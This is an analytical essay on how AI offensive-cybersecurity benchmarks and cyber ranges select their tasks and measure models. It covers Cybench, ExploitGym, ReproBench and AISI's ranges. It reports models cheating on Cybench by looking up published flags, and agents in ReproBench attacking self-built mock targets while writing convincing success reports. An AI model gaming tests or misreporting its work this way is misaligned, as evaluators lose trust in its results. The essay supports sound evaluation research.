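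ErnestScribbler's reanalysis mostly supports METR on how long tasks take people, though it left open whether more capable people did the harder tasks. It doesn't show that the trend in time horizons holds for the kinds of work METR excluded. If horizons doubled every four months on work that software can check and every eight months on other work, after two years they would have grown 64-fold on the first and 8-fold on the second.

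Evidence from real workplaces is recent and limited. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trend in METR's chart, as one would expect if METR's rules favour the tasks on which models improve fastest.

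However, four months is a short period, and Naam estimated the METR-style figures from the models' scores on Epoch's index rather than measuring them directly. The comparison may also mix the times of METR's contractors with those of the companies' own staff. If OpenAI and Google based their horizons on staff times, adjusting for the 5- to 18-fold gap between the times of METR's contractors and maintainers would reduce Naam's ratios to between 2 and 8. The METR-style horizons would still be too long for work inside those companies, but by much less than Naam's ratios suggest.

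## Hacking competition tasks that humans have solved

METR had to pay people to attempt its tasks, but cybersecurity evaluators can often use records of past human attempts. Thousands of teams enter capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, and many organisers announce when a team first solves each puzzle. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) used these records to build *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 tasks that AI companies have since used to report the hacking abilities of new models.

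### How Cybench chose its tasks

Zhang and colleagues chose the competitions first. They wanted contests for professionals, because earlier benchmarks used puzzles for school and university students, and recent ones, because models may have seen older puzzles in training. They then scored the candidates on how many challenges still worked, how easy these were to run, and how good the published solutions were. They selected four competitions, all from 2022 to 2024:

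| Competition | Teams | Tasks in Cybench | Source of the first-solve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox Cyber Apocalypse | 4,493 | 17 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved everything |
| SekaiCTF | 981 | 12 | Automatic announcements |
| GlacierCTF | 831 | 9 | Automatic announcements |
| HKCert | Over 500 | 2 | Organisers' own announcements |

Cybench used first-solve time, which is how long the first team took to solve a challenge, to select tasks with a wide range of difficulty. These times rise fairly smoothly from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Each task also has a script that carries out the solution and checks that it still produces the right flag. So when a model fails a Cybench task, the task is known to be solvable, which was often not the case with the original SWE-bench.

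A challenge that no team solved has no first-solve time, so it can't be placed on this scale. Excluding unsolved challenges removed nothing from the HackTheBox contest, because eight teams solved every challenge. The more important selection took place when organisers wrote the puzzles, because they put in a flaw they knew how to exploit and wanted some teams to find it before the contest ended. A real intruder may face a system with no usable flaw, or with one that would take an expert team months to find.

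Cybench scores are therefore probably higher than models would get on the full range of hacking problems. The benchmark also can't measure progress on problems that no human team has solved, which matters more as scores approach 100%.

The mix of skills is narrow too. Sixteen of the 40 tasks involve cryptography, and only two are in the category for taking control of a program or machine, although an intruder in a company's network might need that skill more often.

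### What a first-solve time measures

The fastest of many teams is much faster than a typical one, and the gap grows with the number of teams. Suppose the logarithms of the teams' times follow a bell curve, and a team one standard deviation slower than the median takes twice as long as the median. The fastest of 100 teams would need about a sixth of the median time, and the fastest of 1,000 about a ninth. With 100 to 1,000 teams, a puzzle with a first-solve time of 11 minutes would therefore take the median team between one and two hours.

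The typical team never solves the hard challenges. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) describes a cryptography challenge that only 32 of 368 teams solved and GPT-5 solved in 35 minutes. A first-solve time covers only the fastest successful attempt, so it leaves out slower solves and the censored attempts of teams that tried and failed.

Other errors make the times too long. Zhang and colleagues count from the start of the contest or the release of the challenge, so the time may include hours that a team spent on other puzzles. For HackTheBox, they checked only the eight teams that solved every challenge, so they may have missed a faster solve by another team.

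One of the HKCert times is partly a guess. Organisers announced 4 hours 52 minutes into the contest that four teams had solved a task called MOTP. Zhang and colleagues recorded 52 minutes because a second batch of challenges had appeared after four hours, and they assumed MOTP was in it since the organisers had labelled the task easy. If MOTP was in the first batch, the recorded time should be 4 hours 52 minutes, more than five times as long.

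First-solve times are still useful for ranking tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, the models together solved 73% of the tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes, and none solved one with a longer first-solve time without hints. But a first-solve time of one hour doesn't mean that a task takes an hour of ordinary professional work.

### From 17.5% to nearly 100%

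In those first tests, each model had one attempt at each task, with a limit of 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%), followed by GPT-4o with 5. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting pass rates close to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and calling the benchmark saturated, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, as cited in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026).

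Weaker models are still far from the maximum score. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gave four models ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks, and they solved between 17% and 27%. Cybench still distinguishes these models from the leaders, but it no longer distinguishes the leaders well from each other.

The tests also changed between 2024 and 2026, as evaluators used different scaffolds, numbers of attempts, and sometimes tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* charts Cybench scores over time and notes that some come from companies' reports "on subsets of problems".

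Each of the 40 tasks left out widens the worst-case bounds by 2.5 percentage points. If a company ran 35 tasks and its model solved them all, it could report 100%, but the score on all 40 could be as low as 87.5%. That uncertainty is small compared with the rise in scores since 2024, but it could easily change which of two leading models ranks higher.

### InterCode-CTF's changing total

The effect of dropping tasks is easier to trace in InterCode-CTF, an older benchmark. *InterCode* (2023) took its 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. Later evaluators found that some tasks no longer worked or didn't suit the tools they gave their models.

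*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2024) dropped 15 tasks. Twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two required a model that could interpret images, and one had an outdated answer because a website had changed. The paper reports that Google DeepMind, which tested Gemini 1.0 on 81 tasks in 2024, dropped the same 15 and seven others. Dropping those 22 would leave 78 tasks, not 81, so either the list or the total must be wrong.

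Evaluators also disagree about which tasks are faulty. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) lists only ten, including one that lacks an essential file. Palisade's agent solved that one, perhaps because Palisade had repaired its copy.

These choices affect what the scores say about the original 100 tasks:

| Test | Tasks solved | Reported score | Bounds for all 100 tasks |
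|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in the original study | 40 of 100 | 40% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.0, by Google DeepMind | 24 of 81 | 30% | 24–43% |
| EnIGMA, another team's agent | 72 of 100 | 72% | 72% |
| Palisade's best agent | 81 of 85 | 95% | 81–96% |

The bounds for Google DeepMind and Palisade don't overlap, so dropped tasks can't explain the difference between 30% and 95%. Palisade used newer OpenAI models and a better scaffold, and it gave its agent up to five attempts at each task.

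The comparison with EnIGMA is less reliable. Palisade presents its result as 95% against 72%, a lead of 23 points. If the 15 tasks that Palisade dropped were also impossible for EnIGMA, then EnIGMA solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%, and the lead shrinks to about 11 points. Palisade also ran GPT-4 with a basic scaffold and one attempt per task. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, as many as in the original study, but its score was 47% rather than 40% because Palisade counted only 85 tasks.

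The worst-case bounds are more cautious than necessary here because most of the tasks Palisade dropped were broken. The two image tasks do work, though, and an attacker could use a model that interprets images. If only those two results are in doubt, Palisade's agent would score between 93% and 95% on the 87 usable tasks, so the text-only constraint made little difference in this case.

### When the answers are online

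Competition tasks that people have solved often have published solutions, because organisers and contestants post explanations after the event. For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues looked for competitions with detailed solutions, which helped them verify the tasks. This rule made the benchmark reliable, but it also selected tasks whose answers a model might have seen in training or might find during a test with internet access.

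Palisade checked for memorised answers by asking its agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. The agent got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which Palisade interpreted as a sign that the tasks were simple. The experiment didn't establish how many answers the model had memorised.

Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, studied cheating during the test. They ran 22 models with web access on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, under three sets of instructions. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked all 1,518 runs, and a person reviewed the cases they couldn't settle.

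When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only passes with no sign of cheating. Of the 22 models, 21 tried to cheat at least once.

However, the average clean pass rate of 26.1% underestimates what the models could do honestly, because a model that looks up an answer might also have been able to work it out. When Kouremetis and colleagues told the models not to cheat, that rate rose to 36.0%, or 34.4% with a sterner warning. Cheating therefore probably added about 5 to 7 points to the average score, rather than the full 15-point gap between all passes and clean ones.

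Without an instruction about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but only 8 cleanly. With the milder instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly. An evaluator who counted the cheated passes as failures would have reported 35% for a model that could solve 87% without cheating. Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, so a difference of up to four tasks could be chance, but the number of clean passes differed by 12.

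Kouremetis and colleagues say Anthropic calculated its near-100% result for Claude Opus 4.6 without checking for cheating. In the audit, the model passed 18 of the 23 tasks under the strictest instructions, 17 of them without cheating. Dreadnode allowed one attempt and at most 30 minutes, so more attempts or more time could have legitimately raised the score. The results for Opus 4.8 suggest that the strongest models could solve nearly all of these tasks without cheating.

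When CAISI searched its past Cybench records, it found that 0.3% of runs contained a successful solution obtained by cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues report that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, but that is a share of passes, not of all runs. Among all their runs without an instruction about cheating, 78 of 506, or 15%, passed by cheating, which is about 50 times CAISI's rate.

Several differences between the audits could account for this:

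- CAISI's records included many older models, and all four cases it confirmed came from o3 and GPT-5. Dreadnode tested newer models.
- Dreadnode gave its models dedicated web-search tools. The models in CAISI's tests had to reach the internet through general programming tools.
- Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the model had tried to cheat, even if the attempt didn't help. CAISI counted only solutions that human reviewers confirmed had come from cheating, and it described its figure as a lower bound.

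A third audit, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. Its auditors counted only confirmed cases, which suggests that the measured rate depends heavily on how cheating is defined. Applying both definitions to the same runs would measure the effect.

Cheating could also distort the trend if newer models are better at finding answers. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave two models web search and three attempts at each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task than it did without web search, and GPT-4o solved one fewer. In 2025, CAISI found that GPT-5 succeeded by using online solutions more often than the older o3 did. But Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, so it isn't clear that cheating exaggerates progress.

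Turning off the internet would stop models from looking up answers, but it would make the test less realistic and wouldn't remove answers that models learned in training. With new, unpublished challenges, evaluators could leave the internet on, because there would be no published answers to look up or learn in training. But they would lose the ready-made human solve times that made old competitions attractive, so they would have to enter models in live contests or pay people to attempt the challenges.

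### How fast hacking time horizons are growing

Researchers have used CTF tasks and other hacking exercises to estimate time horizons like METR's. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined 552 tasks from five benchmarks, including all of Cybench and InterCode-CTF. According to The Decoder's article *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research published a larger study in 2026 that involved ten professional security experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a third estimate, based on the institute's own tasks.

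| Study | Source of human times | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | First-solve times for Cybench, mostly AI-assisted estimates for the rest | 6 minutes at 50% success, for the best models of mid-2025 | About 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus Research | Ten professional experts took part | About 3 hours at 50% success, for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 |
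| AISI | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 16 minutes at 80% success, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026 |

Peters's six-minute horizon was about a tenth of METR's figure for software tasks at the time. Peters suggests that first-solve times could account for much of this gap, because elite teams work much faster than the professionals METR hired. Peters also used Cybench times as reference points when estimating the lengths of the other CTF tasks, so the error would affect those estimates too. If these tasks would take a typical expert six to nine times as long as Peters recorded, the horizon would be 36 to 54 minutes.

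The correction would also change the trend. Peters didn't use first-solve times for the shortest tasks, such as writing a single command, and these were the tasks that the oldest models could sometimes do. If the newest model's horizon were six times too short and the oldest model's were right, the doubling time since 2019 would be about 4.2 months instead of 5, so first-solve times would have made progress look slower than it was.

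The results from Peters and Lyptus can't simply be joined into one trend. Going from 6 minutes to 3 hours takes about five doublings, but the models are less than a year apart. At either study's recent rate, there would have been only about two doublings in that time. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the human times, the tasks and how much work the models could do. Peters allowed at most 25 tool calls per task, while Lyptus let its models use up to two million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

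AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Leaving out any one model moves the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results remain comparable. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap makes the models' estimated horizons too short. It probably also understates the pace of progress, because AISI found in longer tests that newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

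The cap doesn't solve the shortage of hard tasks. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap. AISI also runs two simulated attacks on whole networks, but it leaves them out of its time horizon estimates because there are only two.

Long tasks aren't always the hardest for a model. With a higher token limit, an earlier version of Mythos Preview solved 73% of the CTF tasks that AISI rates as expert-level, which no model could complete before April 2025. Adding tasks that demand unusual expertise, even ones a skilled person could finish in an hour, could therefore reveal weaknesses that longer tasks would miss.

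## Software vulnerabilities that must reproduce in a container

CTF tasks use planted flaws, but evaluators have also built benchmarks from vulnerabilities, or security flaws, in software that people actually use. To be included, a vulnerability must usually be reproducible, meaning that evaluators can trigger it on demand inside a container, an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. This rule makes a model's failures easier to interpret. But it also means that evaluators have already done some of an attacker's work, and that they leave out flaws in systems they can't package.

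### How evaluators check a vulnerability

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, took 1,507 vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz. This Google service looks for flaws in open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it fail. OSS-Fuzz saves that input, so evaluators can check each vulnerability in four steps:

1. Build the program from its code as it was before the fix, and include a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports an error when it misuses memory.
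2. Run the saved input.
3. Confirm that the sanitizer reports an error.
4. Build the patched version, run the same input and confirm that the error is gone.

CyberGym scores models with the same test. The model gets the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and must write its own input to trigger it. The model passes if that input causes an error in the unpatched version but not in the patched one.

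Evaluators need to check that vulnerabilities reproduce because public reports of them are often unreliable. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang et al., 2025) cites research which found that nearly 40% of disclosures lacked a working demonstration or needed manual repair. Even bugs with detailed instructions failed to reproduce more than half the time unless the compiler settings, library versions and operating system matched exactly.

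The check can still reject a correct answer if the patch is bad. When Wang and colleagues examined inputs that crashed the patched programs, they found 18 patches that had not fully fixed the original flaw, so they switched to later versions with complete fixes. Most of CyberGym's tasks come from ARVO, a dataset that now has more than 6,000 reproducible vulnerabilities. According to *ARVO* (2026), 89.4% of the patches it located are correct.

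### From thousands of flaws to a benchmark

CyberGym and SEC-bench both require an input that triggers a known flaw, and SEC-bench also has models write patches. Two other benchmarks require an actual attack. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) has agents try to compromise web applications. CVEs are numbered entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the CyberGym team, gives the agent a triggering input and has it turn this into an attack that takes control of the program.

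| Benchmark | Source pool | Kept | Reasons for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | OSS-Fuzz, which has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities | 1,507 | Uninformative descriptions, fixes for several problems at once, failed reproduction, duplicates |
| SEC-bench | 38,201 entries in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities | 200 | 33,365 lost in the search for adequate bug reports, 3,938 for lack of a sanitizer report, 698 in reproduction and patching |
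| CVE-Bench | CVEs published from 1 May to 14 June 2024 | 40 | Not critical, not a web application, not free and open source, tied to one platform, or not reproducible |
| ExploitGym: ordinary programs | CyberGym and OSV | 520 | No valid triggering input, or an attack would be trivial |
| ExploitGym: V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 403 candidates from Chromium's bug tracker | 185 | Failed validation |
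| ExploitGym: Linux kernel | Two public collections of kernel flaws | 193 | Lower severity, duplicates, failed reproduction |

SEC-bench kept about one in 190 of the entries it started with. Some of those dropped early must have been excluded because SEC-bench only includes programs in C and C++, while OSV covers many other languages.

The last cut is more worrying because Lee and colleagues used AI agents to reproduce the remaining 898 vulnerabilities. The agents built the software in 81.7% of cases, triggered the flaw in 39.4% of those, and produced a working patch for 69.2% of the flaws they triggered. These rates imply that about 164 vulnerabilities dropped out at building, 445 at triggering and 89 at patching.

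Lee and colleagues then used the surviving vulnerabilities to test how well AI agents trigger and patch flaws. The filter had removed many flaws that agents found hard to trigger, so SEC-bench scores probably overstate how well agents would do on the full pool. Losses also varied by project. The agents reproduced 21 of 34 candidates from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, but only 2 of 48 from PHP, which has a much larger and more complex codebase.

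The benchmark was still hard after filtering. The agents that checked the vulnerabilities could use the original bug reports, some of which included a triggering input. The agents under test had much less information, and in 2025 the best of them triggered 18% of the vulnerabilities.

CVE-Bench instead relied on people, who took 5 to 24 hours to set up and reproduce each vulnerability. This helps explain why it has only 40 tasks. A flaw that needed a week of work could easily have ended up among those they "could not reproduce".

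Evaluators can check whether filtering has changed the mix of vulnerabilities. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChainVul* for a benchmark that tests whether models can find flaws by reading code, without having to trigger them. They began with 3,299 vulnerabilities from GitHub projects smaller than 200 megabytes. They dropped 1,170 whose records cited a web page that was no longer available, and drew 1,000 from the rest, mostly at random.

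Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may introduce selection bias. They found that the shares of six of ten broad categories of flaw had changed by less than one standard deviation. Random sampling would give about seven, so the rules seem to have preserved the mix of types. But the remaining flaws could still be easier or harder than the dropped ones. Because every link had to work, a flaw with ten links was more likely to be dropped than a flaw with one, and heavily discussed flaws may differ from obscure ones.

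### Which vulnerabilities survive

The typical vulnerability that meets this requirement is a memory error in an open-source program written in C or C++. Wang and colleagues cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that attribute more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors. But a sanitizer can't detect most logic errors. If a shop's website lets one customer open another's invoices, the program still runs normally.

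CVE-Bench covers some of these flaws because it checks for eight kinds of damage instead of a crash. An agent can succeed, for example, by logging in as an administrator or changing the database. But all its targets are free and open source, and none depends on a particular platform such as Windows. ExploitGym has no tasks for Windows, iOS or Android, and it counts an attack as successful only if the agent manages to run its own code.

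Commercial software is hard to include because evaluators often can't get the old version, build it or share it. A flaw may also depend on a particular chip or on equipment that a container can't reproduce. A few linked containers can represent a website and its database, but testing attacks on whole networks requires a cyber range.

### What a ready-made environment hides

In all four benchmarks, the agent starts with a target that the evaluators have prepared. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a CVE number for each of 30 vulnerabilities in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras. The agent had to identify the product, find and unpack the right version of its firmware, work out which program contained the flaw, run that program without the device, and trigger the flaw.

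Five models attempted each of the 30 vulnerabilities three times, for 450 runs. Counting the best of the three attempts, they succeeded in 8 of the 150 vulnerability–model pairs, or 5.3%. GLM-5.2 had five of the eight successes, and the other four models had three between them. The successes covered only five vulnerabilities, and no model succeeded on the other 25.

The agents were good at gathering information, averaging 13.9 points out of 15 for that stage. They averaged only 3.7 out of 20 for getting the firmware to run. They got full or nearly full marks for running it in 11 of the 150 pairs, and went on to trigger the flaw in 8 of those 11. The overall success rate is the product of the two steps:

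$$\frac{11}{150} \times \frac{8}{11} = \frac{8}{150} \approx 5.3\%$$

A benchmark that supplied the working environment would measure only the second step, where the success rate was 73%. That figure would probably be lower if every agent received a working environment, because the 11 pairs are likely to involve the easier vulnerabilities and the more persistent agents. Still, the example shows that a score on prepared targets can differ greatly from an end-to-end score.

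In 204 runs (45.3%), the agent simulated the target by writing a program with a similar flaw. It attacked that program instead of the real target and often produced a convincing report. For one Xiaomi vulnerability, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable and built a mock-up. In the other run, it checked and found the firmware on a public server.

He and colleagues gave credit for the last two stages only if the agent had used the real firmware. An evaluator who relied on the agents' reports could have counted many of the simulations as successes. Supplying the target largely avoids this problem, because the evaluator can check what happened to it.

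The 5.3% figure comes from a filtered sample too. He and colleagues selected the 30 vulnerabilities from a pool of 696, requiring obtainable firmware and plenty of public information about each flaw. Both conditions make a vulnerability easier to reproduce, so the success rate on firmware flaws in general is probably lower. However, better instructions might help the other four models. All five used the same scaffold and instructions, and He and colleagues attribute GLM-5.2's lead mostly to its persistence in looking for firmware.

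The difference between scores on ReproBench and CyberGym doesn't measure the effect of supplying an environment, since the software, the models and the information given to them also differ. A fairer test would give the same agents the same vulnerabilities with and without a working environment.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, came closer to this. They tested three agents on 80 web vulnerabilities and scored environment setup, finding the flaw and triggering it as separate tasks. For each task, they supplied correct answers from the earlier stages, so an agent that failed at setup could still show that it could trigger the flaw. A fourth task required the whole process.

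The agents did reasonably well on flaws in simple software libraries. They consistently failed on services that needed several components working together, where they could often run the attack code but not trigger the flaw. Leaving out some of the login information reduced performance by more than 33%.

Liu and colleagues also excluded large projects, dropping 520 of their 744 candidates (70%) because the project's code took up more than 30 megabytes. Larger projects probably include more of the multi-part services that the agents struggled with, so even the end-to-end results may overstate the agents' success on web vulnerabilities in general.

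Newer benchmarks cover more stages of an attack but still start with a prepared target. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests agents on everything from finding a flaw to patching it. ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, tests the development of full attacks. He et al. count both among the benchmarks where the target is already built or running when the agent starts.

### Why the same rule can make models look weaker

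Attackers can sometimes avoid building an environment. The owner of a vulnerable website has already set it up and connected it to the internet, and an attacker who targets a router can buy one instead of imitating its hardware. ReproBench therefore measures a task that security researchers do but some attackers could skip, so its 5.3% success rate is not an estimate of how often models could attack these devices.

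Having a private copy of the target still helps an attacker practise. ExploitGym lets the agent reset its target after a failed attempt, whereas crashing a company's server might alert its staff. A supplied environment becomes less realistic as the target becomes harder for an attacker to copy, and is least realistic when only the victim has a copy.

Excluding targets that are hard to package can also hide model capabilities. The firmware in ReproBench is proprietary and device-specific, so the other benchmarks' rules would have excluded most of it. Yet at least one model succeeded on five of the 30 flaws. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a model would fail on every target they couldn't package.

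The source of the vulnerabilities may also lower scores. In the V8 part of ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues found that agents succeeded more often on flaws reported by people than on those found by fuzzing. They suggest that people tend to report more serious flaws that are more clearly useful in an attack, while fuzzing also finds many shallow ones. A real attacker would choose the most useful flaw available, but a benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz includes many that an attacker would ignore.

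Requiring reproducibility also limits a benchmark to flaws that someone has already found, and most of these benchmarks require a patch as well. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 open-source projects for new vulnerabilities, the models found 25 that no benchmark of known flaws could have included. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found 7, including four that both found. GPT-5 had also done better on CyberGym, which suggests that scores on reproducible flaws give some indication of a model's ability to find new ones.

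### What ExploitGym counts as success

In May 2026, ExploitGym's creators reported results for seven models, with two hours per task and the companies' safety filters turned off. Here are four of them:

| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Took control through any flaw | Exploited the intended flaw with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17%) | 226 (25%) | 45 (5%) |
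| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13%) | 210 (23%) | 21 (2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6%) | 65 (7%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (2%) | 36 (4%) | 0 |

The official score is the number of intended flaws the model exploited. This makes comparisons fairer, because every model faces the same problem, and it helps defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is. But it leaves out 69 successful attacks by Mythos Preview and 90 by GPT-5.5 because they used a different flaw. The owner of a compromised computer would not care which flaw the attacker used, so the middle column is more relevant for judging danger. It also shows a much smaller gap between the two models.

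The standard defences were off in the main test, which made the targets easier than most real ones. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and reran only the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45. Luck may explain some of that fall, because the reruns covered only past successes. Rerunning the same tasks with the defences off would show how much of the fall the defences caused.

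ExploitGym also departs from the usual rule that a task must have a known solution. It confirmed that each flaw could be triggered, but not that each could be exploited, so some tasks may be impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, partly because it often decided that the flaw was not exploitable and stopped early. Those decisions earned no credit, though some may have been correct.

Across all the experiments, including some with a six-hour limit, at least one model exploited the intended flaw in 239 tasks, so between 239 and 898 tasks are solvable. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, which puts its success rate on solvable tasks between 17% and 66%. If ExploitGym had kept only tasks with known solutions, as Cybench did, its scores would have been higher, but it would have excluded any solvable tasks that nobody had yet solved.

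Evaluators could narrow the range by separately reporting results on the Linux kernel tasks that come from a Google programme in which people submit working attacks. Those tasks are known to be solvable, so a model's failure on them can't be due to an impossible task.

The two-hour limit, like AISI's token cap, understates progress from older models to newer ones. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview up to six hours, it was still solving more tasks after two hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes.

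### Corrected scoring and nearly solved benchmarks

CVE-Bench scores have risen sharply. In the original 2025 tests, the best agents compromised 13% of the applications within five attempts, even when given a description of the flaw. By February 2026, OpenAI had reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026).

That result used version 1.0 of the benchmark. Auditors had found that parts of its scoring did not properly measure whether an attack had succeeded. Version 2.0 corrected these problems with the help of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of tests for whether an agent benchmark's tasks and scoring are valid. Version 2.1 stopped counting a file upload as a successful attack and instead requires the agent to run code on the server, which is usually a more serious breach.

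A model's score could therefore change between versions even if its abilities did not, so the 90% can't be compared directly with results on version 2.1. Evaluators could measure the effect of the corrections by applying both sets of scoring rules to the same runs.

The number of tasks may also differ. *CyberEvolver* mentions an evaluation on version 1.0 that used only 34 of the 40 tasks. If OpenAI's result came from those 34, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on all 40 would be between about 77% and 92%, depending on how many of the other six it solved. Even 77% would be much higher than the scores from 2025.

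Comparisons on CyberGym need similar care. The best result in the original paper was 22%, from GPT-5 on a random sample of 300 tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares newer models on all 1,507 tasks, but it takes the scores of closed models from their developers and runs the open models itself with a single scaffold. Differences between the closed and open models' scores may therefore partly reflect the test setup.

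Scores also depend on how much help the task gives the model. GPT-4.1 succeeded about 9% of the time when Wang and colleagues described the flaw and 3.5% of the time when they supplied only the code. Reporting scores with and without each kind of help would show how much a model can do on its own.

Supplying the environment can distort the trend in measured capability as well as its level. Suppose a model can set up 5% of targets and trigger the flaw in 20% of those, for an end-to-end success rate of 1%. If a newer model triggers the flaw in 90% but is no better at setup, the benchmark score rises from 20% to 90% while end-to-end success reaches only 4.5%. If the next model can set up half the targets, end-to-end success rises to 45%, but the benchmark score stays at 90%. Evaluators would need to run successive models on a test such as ReproBench to find out whether anything like this is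 happening.

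## UK cyber ranges with and without a planted attack route

Real intruders often have to exploit several weaknesses in a row as they move from one computer to the next. Tests of single vulnerabilities don't measure this, so evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute first adapted public CTF puzzles, then began building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and seldom represented defenders' monitoring.

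AISI's earlier ranges contain a planted route, a series of flaws that leads from the attacker's starting point to the target. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, but AISI reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken through it.

### Why designers plant a route

Cyber ranges are also used to train people, and Garg, Boualouache and colleagues note in *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution* that instructors have to script the attacks by hand. AISI's experts similarly arranged vulnerabilities into what AISI calls "sequential attack chains", which start once the attacker has access to the network.

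A planted route guarantees that the test can be solved, as the solution scripts do in Cybench. It also gives evaluators a list of steps to count, which is useful while models are weak. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, until April 2026. If AISI had counted only finished attacks, every model tested before then would have scored zero.

The drawback of planting a route is that every test network then has a way in, and one that the designers could think of. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of networks that contain such a route, but only 20% of real networks contain one. If the model fails on the rest, its success rate on real networks is 12%.

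How much this matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who will accept any victim can try hundreds of companies and needs only a few weak ones. A spy who wants one company's research has to break into that company's network, which may have no usable route. Scores on ranges with planted routes are therefore a better guide to the threat from criminals like this than from spies.

A fixed chain can also hide a model's skill at the later steps of an attack. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section, so AISI learned little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

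### The Last Ones

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones as a 32-step attack that runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each.

Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Most of its lead therefore came from those three runs, which the average alone would not show.

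*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance.

AISI concluded from the April result only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it does not penalize models for setting off alarms. These gaps make models look stronger than they would against a defended company. The token limit makes models look weaker, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit.

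### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose of Zero Energy is to test whether models can independently find and exploit an attack path in a network "with no intentionally planted route to compromise".

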